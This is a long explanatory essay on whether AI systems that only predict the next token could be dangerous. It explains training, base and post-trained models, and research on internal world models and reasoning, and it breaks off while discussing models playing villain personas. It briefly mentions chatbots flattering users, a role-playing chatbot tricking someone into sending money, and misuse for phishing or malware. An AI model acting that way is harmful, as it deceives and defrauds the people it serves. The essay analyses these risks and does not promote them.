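# Could a system that only predicts the next word be dangerous?

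## What a next-token predictor is, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because much the same description fits the word suggestions on a phone keyboard, sceptics often call these systems "autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots", and some of them conclude that a machine that only guesses the next word cannot threaten anyone. Some opponents reply that a machine can be dangerous without having a mind. They say that a good enough guesser, asked to continue a villain's words, will write what the villain would write, and that viruses kill people without thinking or feeling anything. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a surprising amount of it arises because people use the phrase "only predicts the next word" for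 quite different machines.

### How a model learns to predict, and how it writes

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, formalised word prediction in the late 1940s. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still introduces it as a guessing game in which one player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word, learning the right word after each guess. A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are about one token each, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

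At each point in a text the model computes

P(next token | text so far),

where the bar means "given". For the opening "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, with the vocabulary cut down to four words, has "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. A real vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of tokens, and every one of them gets some probability, however small.

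Nobody has to mark the answers during training, because the text already contains the next token. The cost at each position, which engineers call the loss, is

loss = −ln P(actual next token | text so far).

Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris" and the model is predicting the word after "is". If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If it gives "Paris" only 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.303, about 22 times as much. Each further division of the probability by ten adds another 2.303, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, in a large model) slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Since logarithms turn products into sums, a low total loss over a passage means the model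 gives the whole passage a high probability.

The loss has no term for truth, usefulness or harm. If the training text had contained "Lyon", then predicting "Lyon" would have given a low loss. Throughout this stage, the model's outputs don't change its surroundings, including the text it receives next. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training procedure ignores each guess and supplies the correct text before the next one.

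To write text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, about nine runs in ten continue with "Paris". Always choosing the most likely token instead tends to make the text generic and repetitive. Drawing strictly by the probabilities produces some odd words, because the small probabilities of many unlikely tokens add up. A common remedy is a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

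A next-token predictor can answer questions without any added mechanism, because the web text it learns from contains many questions followed by their answers. If the input is the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and a cue that an answer comes next, "Charles" is a likely next token. Once "Charles" is added to the input, "Darwin" is a likely next token.

### Three systems with one nickname

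A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Next-token prediction is still the standard training objective, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025). Some developers also train their models to predict tokens further ahead, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with V3.

A base model continues documents, and it may not treat a question as a request. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper describes asking GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, who was president in 1880. GPT-2 continued the sentence in the style of a history book, with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. Piper grants that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. With a larger base model, the user can get much further by arranging the text well. Millière's *The Alignment Problem in Context*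 (2023) gives the example of a prompt that lists English sentences with their French translations and ends with an untranslated one. The most likely continuation is the missing translation, and the model produces it without any change to its parameters. A base model can even serve as a chatbot. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how to do this in two steps. The first is to write a program that alternates the user's text with the model's, and the second is to add an opening passage that describes the assistant and shows some sample dialogue.

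A post-trained model has gone through further training, which starts with more next-token prediction. Developers collect instructions together with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats this step as identical to the earlier training except that the dataset is much smaller and of higher quality. The objective then changes with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well on a task or with a judge, whether or not they were likely text to begin with.

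A model with tool use still emits tokens, but it runs inside a program that executes some of its text as a web search, a shell command, an email or a payment. Because that program is separate from the model, engineers can attach tools to a base model as easily as to a post-trained one. Shanahan and colleagues had that combination in mind when they wrote of systems with little or no fine-tuning and unrestricted internet access.

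Hardly anyone outside research now uses a base model. The familiar chatbots are post-trained and increasingly come with tools. Piper's article describes both a base model and a chatbot with tools. She could not find a convenient website that offered a base model, so she asked Claude, which had access to her computer, to find one and install it. Within five minutes she had GPT-2. Meanwhile, in another window, Claude was rewriting parts of a video game for her. When the game crashed, it found the screenshot of the error on her desktop and fixed the problem. People call both GPT-2 and the system that installed it "autocomplete", and then apply conclusions about one to the other.

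### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Whether next-token prediction is enough to make a system dangerous can be a question about training or about operation. The training question is whether a system could be dangerous if prediction were the only training it ever got. Base models are the test case for this, and today's chatbots provide only indirect evidence. The operation question is whether a system can be dangerous if all it does when it runs is produce one token after another. That description fits all three systems, including one with access to a bank account.

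Piper's article argues that ChatGPT and its rivals are not simply next-token predictors, because prediction was only the first stage of their training. A reader replied in the comments that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training merely shifts the distribution. Piper is describing how the systems were made and the reader is describing how they run, so they can both be right on that point. They do disagree about how much the later training contributes. Piper attributes almost all the intelligent behaviour of these systems to the work done after the base model exists, while the reader thinks almost all the information is already in the base model.

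"Prediction" also loses some of its meaning after post-training. A base model's probabilities estimate how text of the kind it was trained on would continue. A post-trained model still produces probabilities for a program to sample from, but they no longer estimate the contents of any existing body of text. Saying that such a model "predicts the next token" when it runs means little more than that it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens.

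We cannot tell what happens inside a model from the fact that it was trained only to predict. Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He points out that natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum. By analogy, training a model to predict doesn't guarantee that it contains only word statistics. The analogy doesn't establish what a particular model does contain, and for that Alexander turns to research on the internal workings of models.

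### Capability and danger

A dangerous capability is an ability that would allow serious harm if it were exercised, whoever or whatever directs it. A model can have such a capability without endangering anyone. For example, a model that could write a working program for breaking into hospital networks endangers nobody while it is stored on a disk in a locked drawer. For it to be dangerous, a malicious user, a badly chosen prompt, or the model's own goals, if it has any, must direct the ability at a harmful end. The output must also reach a person who acts on it or a tool that carries it out.

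Much of the research on harm from language models concerns misuse, where a person uses a model's abilities to do deliberate harm. Millière lists targeted phishing, malware that evades detection, and what he calls information hazards, meaning accurate information that people can use to do harm. For example, he says GPT-4 could give accurate information about unconventional weapons that was public but hard to find. He frames the problem in terms of behaviour to avoid having to decide whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions.

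Hardly anyone denies that a text predictor can do small harms. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson from an online course, Bergstrom and West defend describing chatbots as autocomplete but also warn that they flatter their users. The dispute is about whether a text predictor could cause harm on the scale of an epidemic or a crippled power grid.

### The argument

With those distinctions in place, the case for danger comes down to four premises.

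1. Training on next-token prediction gives a model dangerous capabilities.
2. A prompt can direct those capabilities at harm, even though the model has no aims of its own.
3. The model's output reaches the world, through people who act on it or through tools that execute it.
4. How much harm follows depends on what is done, and not on whether the thing that did it understood or felt anything.

If all four premises hold, a system that only predicts can be dangerous. Under premises 1, 2 and 3, the system has capability, direction and access, respectively. Premise 4 is that it needs nothing else to be dangerous.

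Supporters defend premise 1 by pointing to what good prediction requires. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. To predict the answer accurately, a model would have to work out what the professor knows and how the professor would apply it. A model that could do this on questions it had never seen would itself be able to reason about physics. The argument assumes a predictor that good and doesn't establish how close training gets to one. If the argument holds for physics, it should hold equally well for virology or for breaking into computers.

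Premise 2 rests on the observation that a model trained on human writing can continue the text of harmful people as well as harmless ones. For premise 3, Shanahan and colleagues mention email, social media and bank accounts. They also illustrate premise 4 with a chatbot that tricks someone into sending real money to a real account. That person is harmed even if the chatbot was only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any goals, so their worry about the consequences doesn't depend on the machine scheming.

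Opponents have two main replies, and both are more serious than the word "autocomplete" suggests.

The objection from understanding is that doing serious harm competently requires understanding, which predictors lack. Bergstrom and West write that language models do not reason the way people do and lack even a basic sense of true and false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2023, in a passage that appears in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, that the models cannot understand because they lack "generative world models", roughly, internal models of how things behave. In its strongest form, the objection is that carrying out a harmful project is much harder than writing harmful text. Growing a pathogen or moving undetected through a guarded network takes many steps, and problems arise that no document recorded beforehand, such as a culture dying or a defender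 changing a password. Someone who does not understand why a step works cannot fix it when it fails. A machine that strings together likely phrases would therefore produce a protocol that reads well but contains a fatal mistake that goes uncorrected.

Newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may not escape the objection either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30% and 60% of such steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Many steps did have an effect, and the figures cover only the written steps, not the computation that produced the answers. Still, they are a reason not to treat fluent written reasoning as proof of understanding. The objection targets premise 1.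 Someone who presses it can fully accept premise 4, that harm depends only on what is done, and still deny that a mere predictor could do what causes the harm.

The objection from goals is directed at premise 2. On this view, an adversary is frightening because it wants something. It keeps going when its first plan fails, looks for another route when people block it, and hides what it is doing if hiding helps. A predictor has no stake in any outcome. A prompt can lead it to write about revenge or survival, but the next paragraph can switch to a soup recipe, and nothing in the machine will resist the change. When the persistence comes from a person who keeps typing, that person is the danger, and the model is a tool like a chemistry textbook or a search engine. Societies already have laws and police to deal with people who misuse powerful tools. Defenders of premise 2 therefore have to show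 either that a prompt can give a model steady enough direction to matter without a person behind every step, or that misuse of such a capable tool would be a far bigger problem than misuse of older ones.

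## Does predicting text produce understanding and reasoning?

The objection from understanding is a challenge to premise 1, the claim that next-token prediction gives a model dangerous capabilities. In its simplest form, the objection is that a machine built to guess words learns only about words. "Understanding" here means having an internal model of what a text is about. A system that understands chess notation, for example, has something inside it that corresponds to the board. Some philosophers require more than this, but researchers can test for an internal model, and whether the instructions a machine writes would work depends far more on having one than on meeting any further requirement.

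### What good prediction demands

The physics professor example in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It illustrates what very good prediction would require, but not how far training pushes a model towards it. Calculating the loss gives some idea of that. Suppose a fluent model with no physics gives the decisive token in the professor's answer a probability of 0.1, and a model that has learned the physics gives it 0.9. Learning the physics lowers the loss on that token by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, or 0.0022 per token when averaged over a 1,000-token transcript. Grammar and topic affect nearly every token, so learning them reduces the average loss much more, and gradient descent will tend to learn them first. A model can therefore write in a professor's style long before it can answer physics questions correctly, and a tiny improvement in average loss late in training may conceal a large gain in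 physics. Millière describes a similar pattern, in which next-token prediction improved gradually and predictably as developers enlarged their models and training sets, while scores on arithmetic and multi-step reasoning sometimes jumped.

Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten compares brains and language models level by level. Evolution could not specify everything about a brain in advance, and companies could not do so for a model, so both relied on a learning procedure. For brains, Alexander takes this to be predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction fails. For language models, it is next-token prediction. Both procedures preserve whatever made the predictions accurate. A person facing a tiger best predicts the next second by having learned that tigers pounce, and a child learns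 to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". At the lowest level are neurons or numerical parameters, whose workings look nothing like arithmetic or tigers.

The comparison is only a weak reason to expect language models to model the world as deeply as brains do. Predictive coding is one of several theories of the brain. Brains also predict light, sound and pain, while language models predict what people wrote about them. Alexander accepts that some differences between brains and language models may be important, and he attributes them to what each had to predict. The best-known argument against language models starts from this difference in what they predict.

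### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the argument with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with the sort of praise B used to send, because A reads meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give a useful answer.

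Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as a speaker's intentions or the objects being discussed. They argue that a system given only the words, which they call form, can't learn meaning because it has no access to what lies outside language. A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) that joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to what they mean.

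The octopus story supports two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is philosophical, that the octopus's messages have no meaning for the octopus, and the second is a forecast that it will fail when A needs help with something new. Only the forecast bears on danger, and it depends heavily on what the octopus overheard, which was two people chatting. A language model's training text includes survival manuals, mechanics textbooks and a lot of writing about bears. Text on that scale carries some of the structure of the world it describes, much as a long enough list of distances between towns fixes the map, apart from its orientation. A model could recover such structure and send A a workable design for a spear, which would save A even if the model lacked meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

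Their argument remains strong for knowledge that nobody has written down. The text may contain nothing about how a healthy cell culture smells or how hard to push on a stuck valve, and a system cannot learn from text what the text does not constrain, however well it predicts.

### Looking inside trained models

The first widely discussed test of whether a predictor builds a model of its subject used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games. Each move was a token naming a square, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. The team then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to identify the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe misidentified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the model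 was untrained. A probe might find information that the model doesn't use, so the team also altered the internal activity as though a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. Gary Marcus's complaint that language models lack internal models of how things behave looks doubtful for this model, at least within the game.

Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the company's researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, they found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word that would end it. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that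 led up to "green". The word that would end the line influenced the words before it, even though the model produced one token at a time. The researchers cautioned that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A later Anthropic study from 2025 examined how a model predicts where a line of text will break, which is a literal case of next-token prediction. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the line already has and determine whether another word will fit. According to Astral Codex Ten's rough account, the model represents the count as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions and compares it with the line width by rotating one such curve against another. A separate internal signal for every possible count would take about a hundred signals for a hundred-character line, and a single signal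 that rises with the count would be too imprecise. Gradient descent produced the curves, without anyone designing them, because they made line breaks easier to predict.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after it learned to predict text, so neither result cleanly shows what prediction alone can do. The model probably learned to handle line breaks from prediction, since ordinary text is full of them. It is less certain that it learned to rhyme this way, because later training may have rewarded good verse. The Othello model was trained only on prediction, but its task was limited to a 64-square board.

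There is also evidence that accurate prediction can leave the underlying subject unlearned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets orbiting stars and turned their positions into tokens. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences, about 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction captures, and 1 is the maximum). Kepler could predict orbits too, by fitting ellipses, but it took Newton to explain them with a force that also applies to other problems. To find out which of the two their model resembled, the researchers trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. They then searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

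F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers ran the same search on a comparison system that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

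Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, and their results complicate the earlier finding. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a model on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other positions. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the standard design for language models) scored 0.703 after Othello training and 0.708 without it. Its score for telling different positions apart was 0.624 after the training and 0.843 without it. With Othello training, four other designs improved on the first measure but got worse on the second. When they trained a model to output the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves exactly right, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict legal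 moves. Even when a probe can find a board inside a model, the model may not use that board when it learns something new.

It is unclear how far the orbit result generalises. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of it to how the original team prepared the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. The model only partly learned how the positions were arranged, and without a reliable measure of distance it couldn't find a law that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With only the two latest positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about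 0.999). With 100 positions, it encoded the force less precisely (about 0.9) and instead encoded the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.998).

The version that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy favours whatever predicts best on the data provided, which isn't always the deeper explanation. For a planet on a regular orbit, an ellipse is enough. Human writing is far more varied, covering orbits but also tides, falling ladders and forces themselves, so a trick that works for only one of these does little to improve predictions overall. That is a reason to expect deeper understanding from training on text than from training on orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect, though they didn't test it, that a curve-fitter will fail in situations unlike any in its training data. The hope that text predictors will be very bad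 at novel and dangerous projects therefore depends on their being mostly curve-fitters.

### Long chains of steps

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, drew wide attention as evidence that reasoning models don't really reason. The team compared reasoning models with closely matched ordinary ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. The reasoning models also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them to solve.

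Some of those zeros were the experimenters' fault, because they included puzzles with no solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that this can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the boat's capacity. With a boat for three, no model could have solved the versions with six or more pairs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) added that the models may have been running out of room to write their answers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the paper concluded that lack of room was not the main problem on that puzzle.

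Accuracy may also collapse partly because longer puzzles give a solver more chances to slip. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the length of the shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with N disks as 2ᴺ − 1 moves. That is 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right, however long the puzzle, would finish the 8-disk puzzle without a mistake about 77% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. This can't be the full explanation, since Lawsen argues in the reply that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. But it does mean that a fall to zero on long puzzles is weak evidence that a solver can't reason.

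Critics of language models, the computer scientist Yann LeCun among them, have turned the same arithmetic into a general argument that next-token prediction cannot sustain long pieces of work. If a model errs on a fraction ε of tokens, the chance that a text of L tokens contains no error is

(1 − ε)ᴸ.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 500-token text contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%. A long computer program or laboratory protocol would almost certainly contain a mistake. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected.

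The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster to some extent, because a model that has the wrong method for a problem will go wrong repeatedly on that problem and not on others. If nine texts in ten are flawless and the tenth contains 50 errors, the average error rate can still be 1%, yet 90% of the texts are right. The formula also treats every departure from a single correct text as an error, although most sentences have many acceptable versions. Dependence between errors can also make results worse. During training the model always continues a correct text, but when it writes it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch, known as exposure bias, can make one early mistake lead to many more. When Liu and colleagues trained a model of orbits on exact coordinates, small initial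 errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this, because it trained the model to continue from slightly wrong positions.

Correcting errors changes the result even more. If the 500 tokens form ten steps of 50, each step has a 60.5% chance of being right at the same 1% error rate. If a reliable check follows every step and the model gets up to five attempts at each, the chance that all five attempts at a step fail is 0.395⁵, or about 1%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps correctly rises to 91%. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) also argues, without these numbers, that a separate program that detects errors and backtracks could correct the mistakes of a model whose individual predictions are good.

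In practice, then, it matters whether reliable checks exist. Programmers have plenty, since a compiler or a test suite reports many kinds of mistake within seconds. Someone growing a bacterium may wait days to learn that a step failed and still not know which one. A base model has no built-in checker. It has probably also had limited practice in noticing errors, because most published text is finished work whose writers have already removed their mistakes.

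### Are human authors a ceiling?

A model trained on human writing could also become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Such a model could be more dangerous than one that can add nothing some expert didn't already know. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which doctors record the case histories of patients with an unknown disease. One patient farms bats, arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors can write this down without a theory of the disease, but someone who has to predict "fever" accurately, for patient after patient, needs something close to a theory.

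Arithmetic shows that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose an author multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author had to do one multiplication, but a reader who sees only "8,633 =" and wants to predict the rest has to find the factors. No known method can practically do this for numbers of several hundred digits. The text contains the results of processes that its author did not have to understand or reverse, and a predictor gets a lower loss for each one it works out.

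The training objective therefore doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. But a model may not reach the superhuman ability that perfect prediction would require, and no amount of training on factoring equations will make large factoring problems easy. The loss also rewards predicting what people actually write. Given the opening of a weak student's essay, the best prediction is a weak essay with a weak student's mistakes. A base model might be capable of better chemistry than it shows, and to get it, a user would have to supply a context in which good chemistry was the likely continuation.

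### Tasks that word-by-word training fails to teach

A third criticism is that the training itself is at fault. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple task on which next-token training fails even with plenty of data. The task uses a map with a central town and several roads that lead out of it and never meet again. The input lists the connections between towns in random order, then names the start (the centre) and a goal at the end of one road. The model has to write the route. With two roads, for example, one might run from the centre through towns 7 and 21 to 40, and the other through 3 and 18 to 55. If the goal is 55, the answer is "centre, 3, 18, 55".

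Only the first step out of the centre is hard. To choose it, the model must look ahead to see which road reaches the goal, or trace the route backwards from 55, which is easier because every town has only one neighbour closer to the centre. Training on the next token discourages both. When the model learns to predict 18, it has already been given the 3, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Once the model has this shortcut, every token except the first is easy, so it can learn the whole method only from the first. If the method takes five operations in a row and the model could try ten possibilities for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and one with four of the five right predicts the first token no better than a guess.

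The experiments matched this account. The researchers trained several models, including GPT-2 large, on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, accuracy stayed at about 1/d, where d is the number of roads, which is the rate expected from picking a road at random. When the researchers forced a wrong first step, the models followed the wrong road to its end almost every time, as a model using the shortcut should. When they reversed the answers, so the model wrote the route from the goal back to the centre, even small models trained from scratch could learn the task.

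Later work has mostly confirmed the failure and looked for remedies. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes it to optimisation under the next-token objective, since the same kind of network can learn the solution with a slightly different objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried hiding the earlier part of the answer and making the model predict all of it at once. This worked only on some of the easier maps, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also found it inconsistent. Two newer methods work better. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models trained to predict several tokens ahead solved the task where next-token models failed, and also did better on number puzzles and logic problems. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports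 close to 100% on every version of the map after also training the model to predict its own next internal state.

One theorem seems to contradict all this. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. This is true even of a linear predictor, which just adds up weighted inputs. In a single step, a linear predictor cannot work out whether exactly one of two switches is on. But each token it produces becomes an input for the next, so it can break a long calculation into a series of simple ones.

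The texts must therefore spell out the intermediate steps. In one of Malach's examples, parity, the learner must say whether a hidden selection of digits in a string of n zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Methods based on gradient descent need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ if they learn from questions and answers alone, which is about a trillion steps when n is 40. The problem becomes tractable when the training text includes a few intermediate results. Malach also trained a simple network to multiply four-digit numbers, using only next-token prediction on worked examples. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, while GPT-4 scored 5.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 1.2%.

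Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the theorem and the map task are compatible. Their models had to name the first town before writing anything else, and the route traced backwards, which would have helped, never appeared before the answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two situations as separate learning problems, one where the learner sees the steps and one where it sees only questions and final answers.

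Malach concludes that if any computer program could match human intelligence, a next-token predictor could in theory learn to do so. This refutes the claim that prediction is too simple a task to produce intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about what a model can learn from internet text, because the proof uses training texts generated by running the calculation that the model is meant to learn. Anyone who wants to train a model this way must already have the program. Malach notes that text containing all the necessary steps may be hard or impossible to get.

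Ordinary writing falls somewhere between these extremes. It contains millions of worked examples in algebra and programming, but far fewer records of how an expert decided what to try next. The rhyming couplets suggest that the map task is unusually hard to learn. They also require choosing the end of a line before its beginning, and Claude managed it. This is plausibly because even a vague idea of where a line is heading helps to predict the words in the middle, so training can reward planning a little at a time. In the map task, a partial plan doesn't improve prediction at all.

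### How much understanding a dangerous capability needs

These results are easier to reconcile if understanding comes in degrees and predictors build partial models, which are good where predicting the training text required accuracy and unreliable elsewhere. Millière takes a similar middle position between the view that language models are parrots and claims that they have general intelligence. He also cites evidence that they can learn an experimental strategy from examples in a prompt and use it to find causal relations that were not in their training data. This counts against the idea that a system trained only by passive prediction can never work out what causes what.

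A dangerous capability requires a sufficiently accurate model of the relevant part of the world and a way to notice when a step has failed. The model can be accurate enough without capturing underlying causes, as ellipses can describe planets' orbits without Newton's laws. Someone who uses a language model to break into a computer network needs commands that work on that network. A command can work whether or not "password" means anything to the language model in Bender and Koller's sense. The objection that language models lack understanding is strongest for projects that depend on unwritten skill and slow feedback, such as much of laboratory biology, and weakest for software, where the instructions are text and the computer reports most failures immediately.

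Current systems can do a lot in such fields, whether their understanding is partial or complete. One blogger, writing in AGI Friday, judges that a week with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of 2026, gets more software written than a week with a full-time junior developer. The same article mentions the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. An AI system made progress on it by applying an idea from a different branch of mathematics. That is hard to describe as stitching together likely phrases, unless the description also covers what mathematicians do.

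These models were trained on more than next-token prediction, however. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that only early models such as GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 learned from prediction alone. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which can reward a working program or a correct proof. The achievements of 2026 are therefore good evidence that a system that emits one token at a time can do advanced technical work, but only indirect evidence about base models, which are trained only on prediction. The direct evidence about prediction alone is narrower. Models trained this way have recovered board positions from lists of moves, learned four-digit multiplication from worked examples, and predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity.

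A base model with patchy understanding could still contribute to serious harm if someone else supplied what it lacked. For example, a programmer with modest skills can run each piece of code the model writes, paste any error message back into the prompt and ask for another attempt. The programmer can do this without knowing why the code failed, even if the model can't detect the failure itself.

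## The argument from playing a villain

The programmer who keeps pasting error messages into the prompt also decides what the code is for, but premise 2 is that a prompt can set the direction without a person at every step. This is because a model that continues a text also continues what the people in it say and do. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* compares a model after the first stage of training to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine", and adds that predicting text accurately involves writing realistic conversations between people. The training text includes swindlers and murderers, as well as fictional machines that turn on their makers.

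### How a predictor settles on a speaker

Most texts contain clues about who is writing, and those clues help with prediction. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a sentence that starts "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it, a model has to estimate what else a person who believes this would believe, because facts about root vegetables are little help. Andreas argues that language models do roughly this, forming a partial estimate of the beliefs and aims of whoever produced the text so far, which affects what they write next.

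Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten statements by one author, with no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles and then had it write new ones. About a third fitted an A author, about a third fitted a B author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed both, so the network had kept the types of author separate instead of blending them. A simple probe could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network with the average activity for A articles, it wrote A statements 89% of the time. He concludes that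 the network as a whole has no coherent set of beliefs, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next, but that it can behave like an author who has one.

Something similar happens with real text. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and setting that unit high or low made the network write praise or complaints. Larger models can still fail to keep a speaker consistent. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 passage that keeps the tone of a grieving writer but contradicts itself, with a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and whose mother always made it for them as a child.

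The idea can be written as a formula. Let c stand for a character, meaning a speaker or author whose text the model might be continuing. Then

P(next token | text) = Σ_c P(c | text) × P(next token | text, c),

where Σ_c means "add up over all the characters". The first factor is how likely it is, given the text so far, that c is the one speaking. The second is how likely c would be to produce that token. The same formula works for whole lines.

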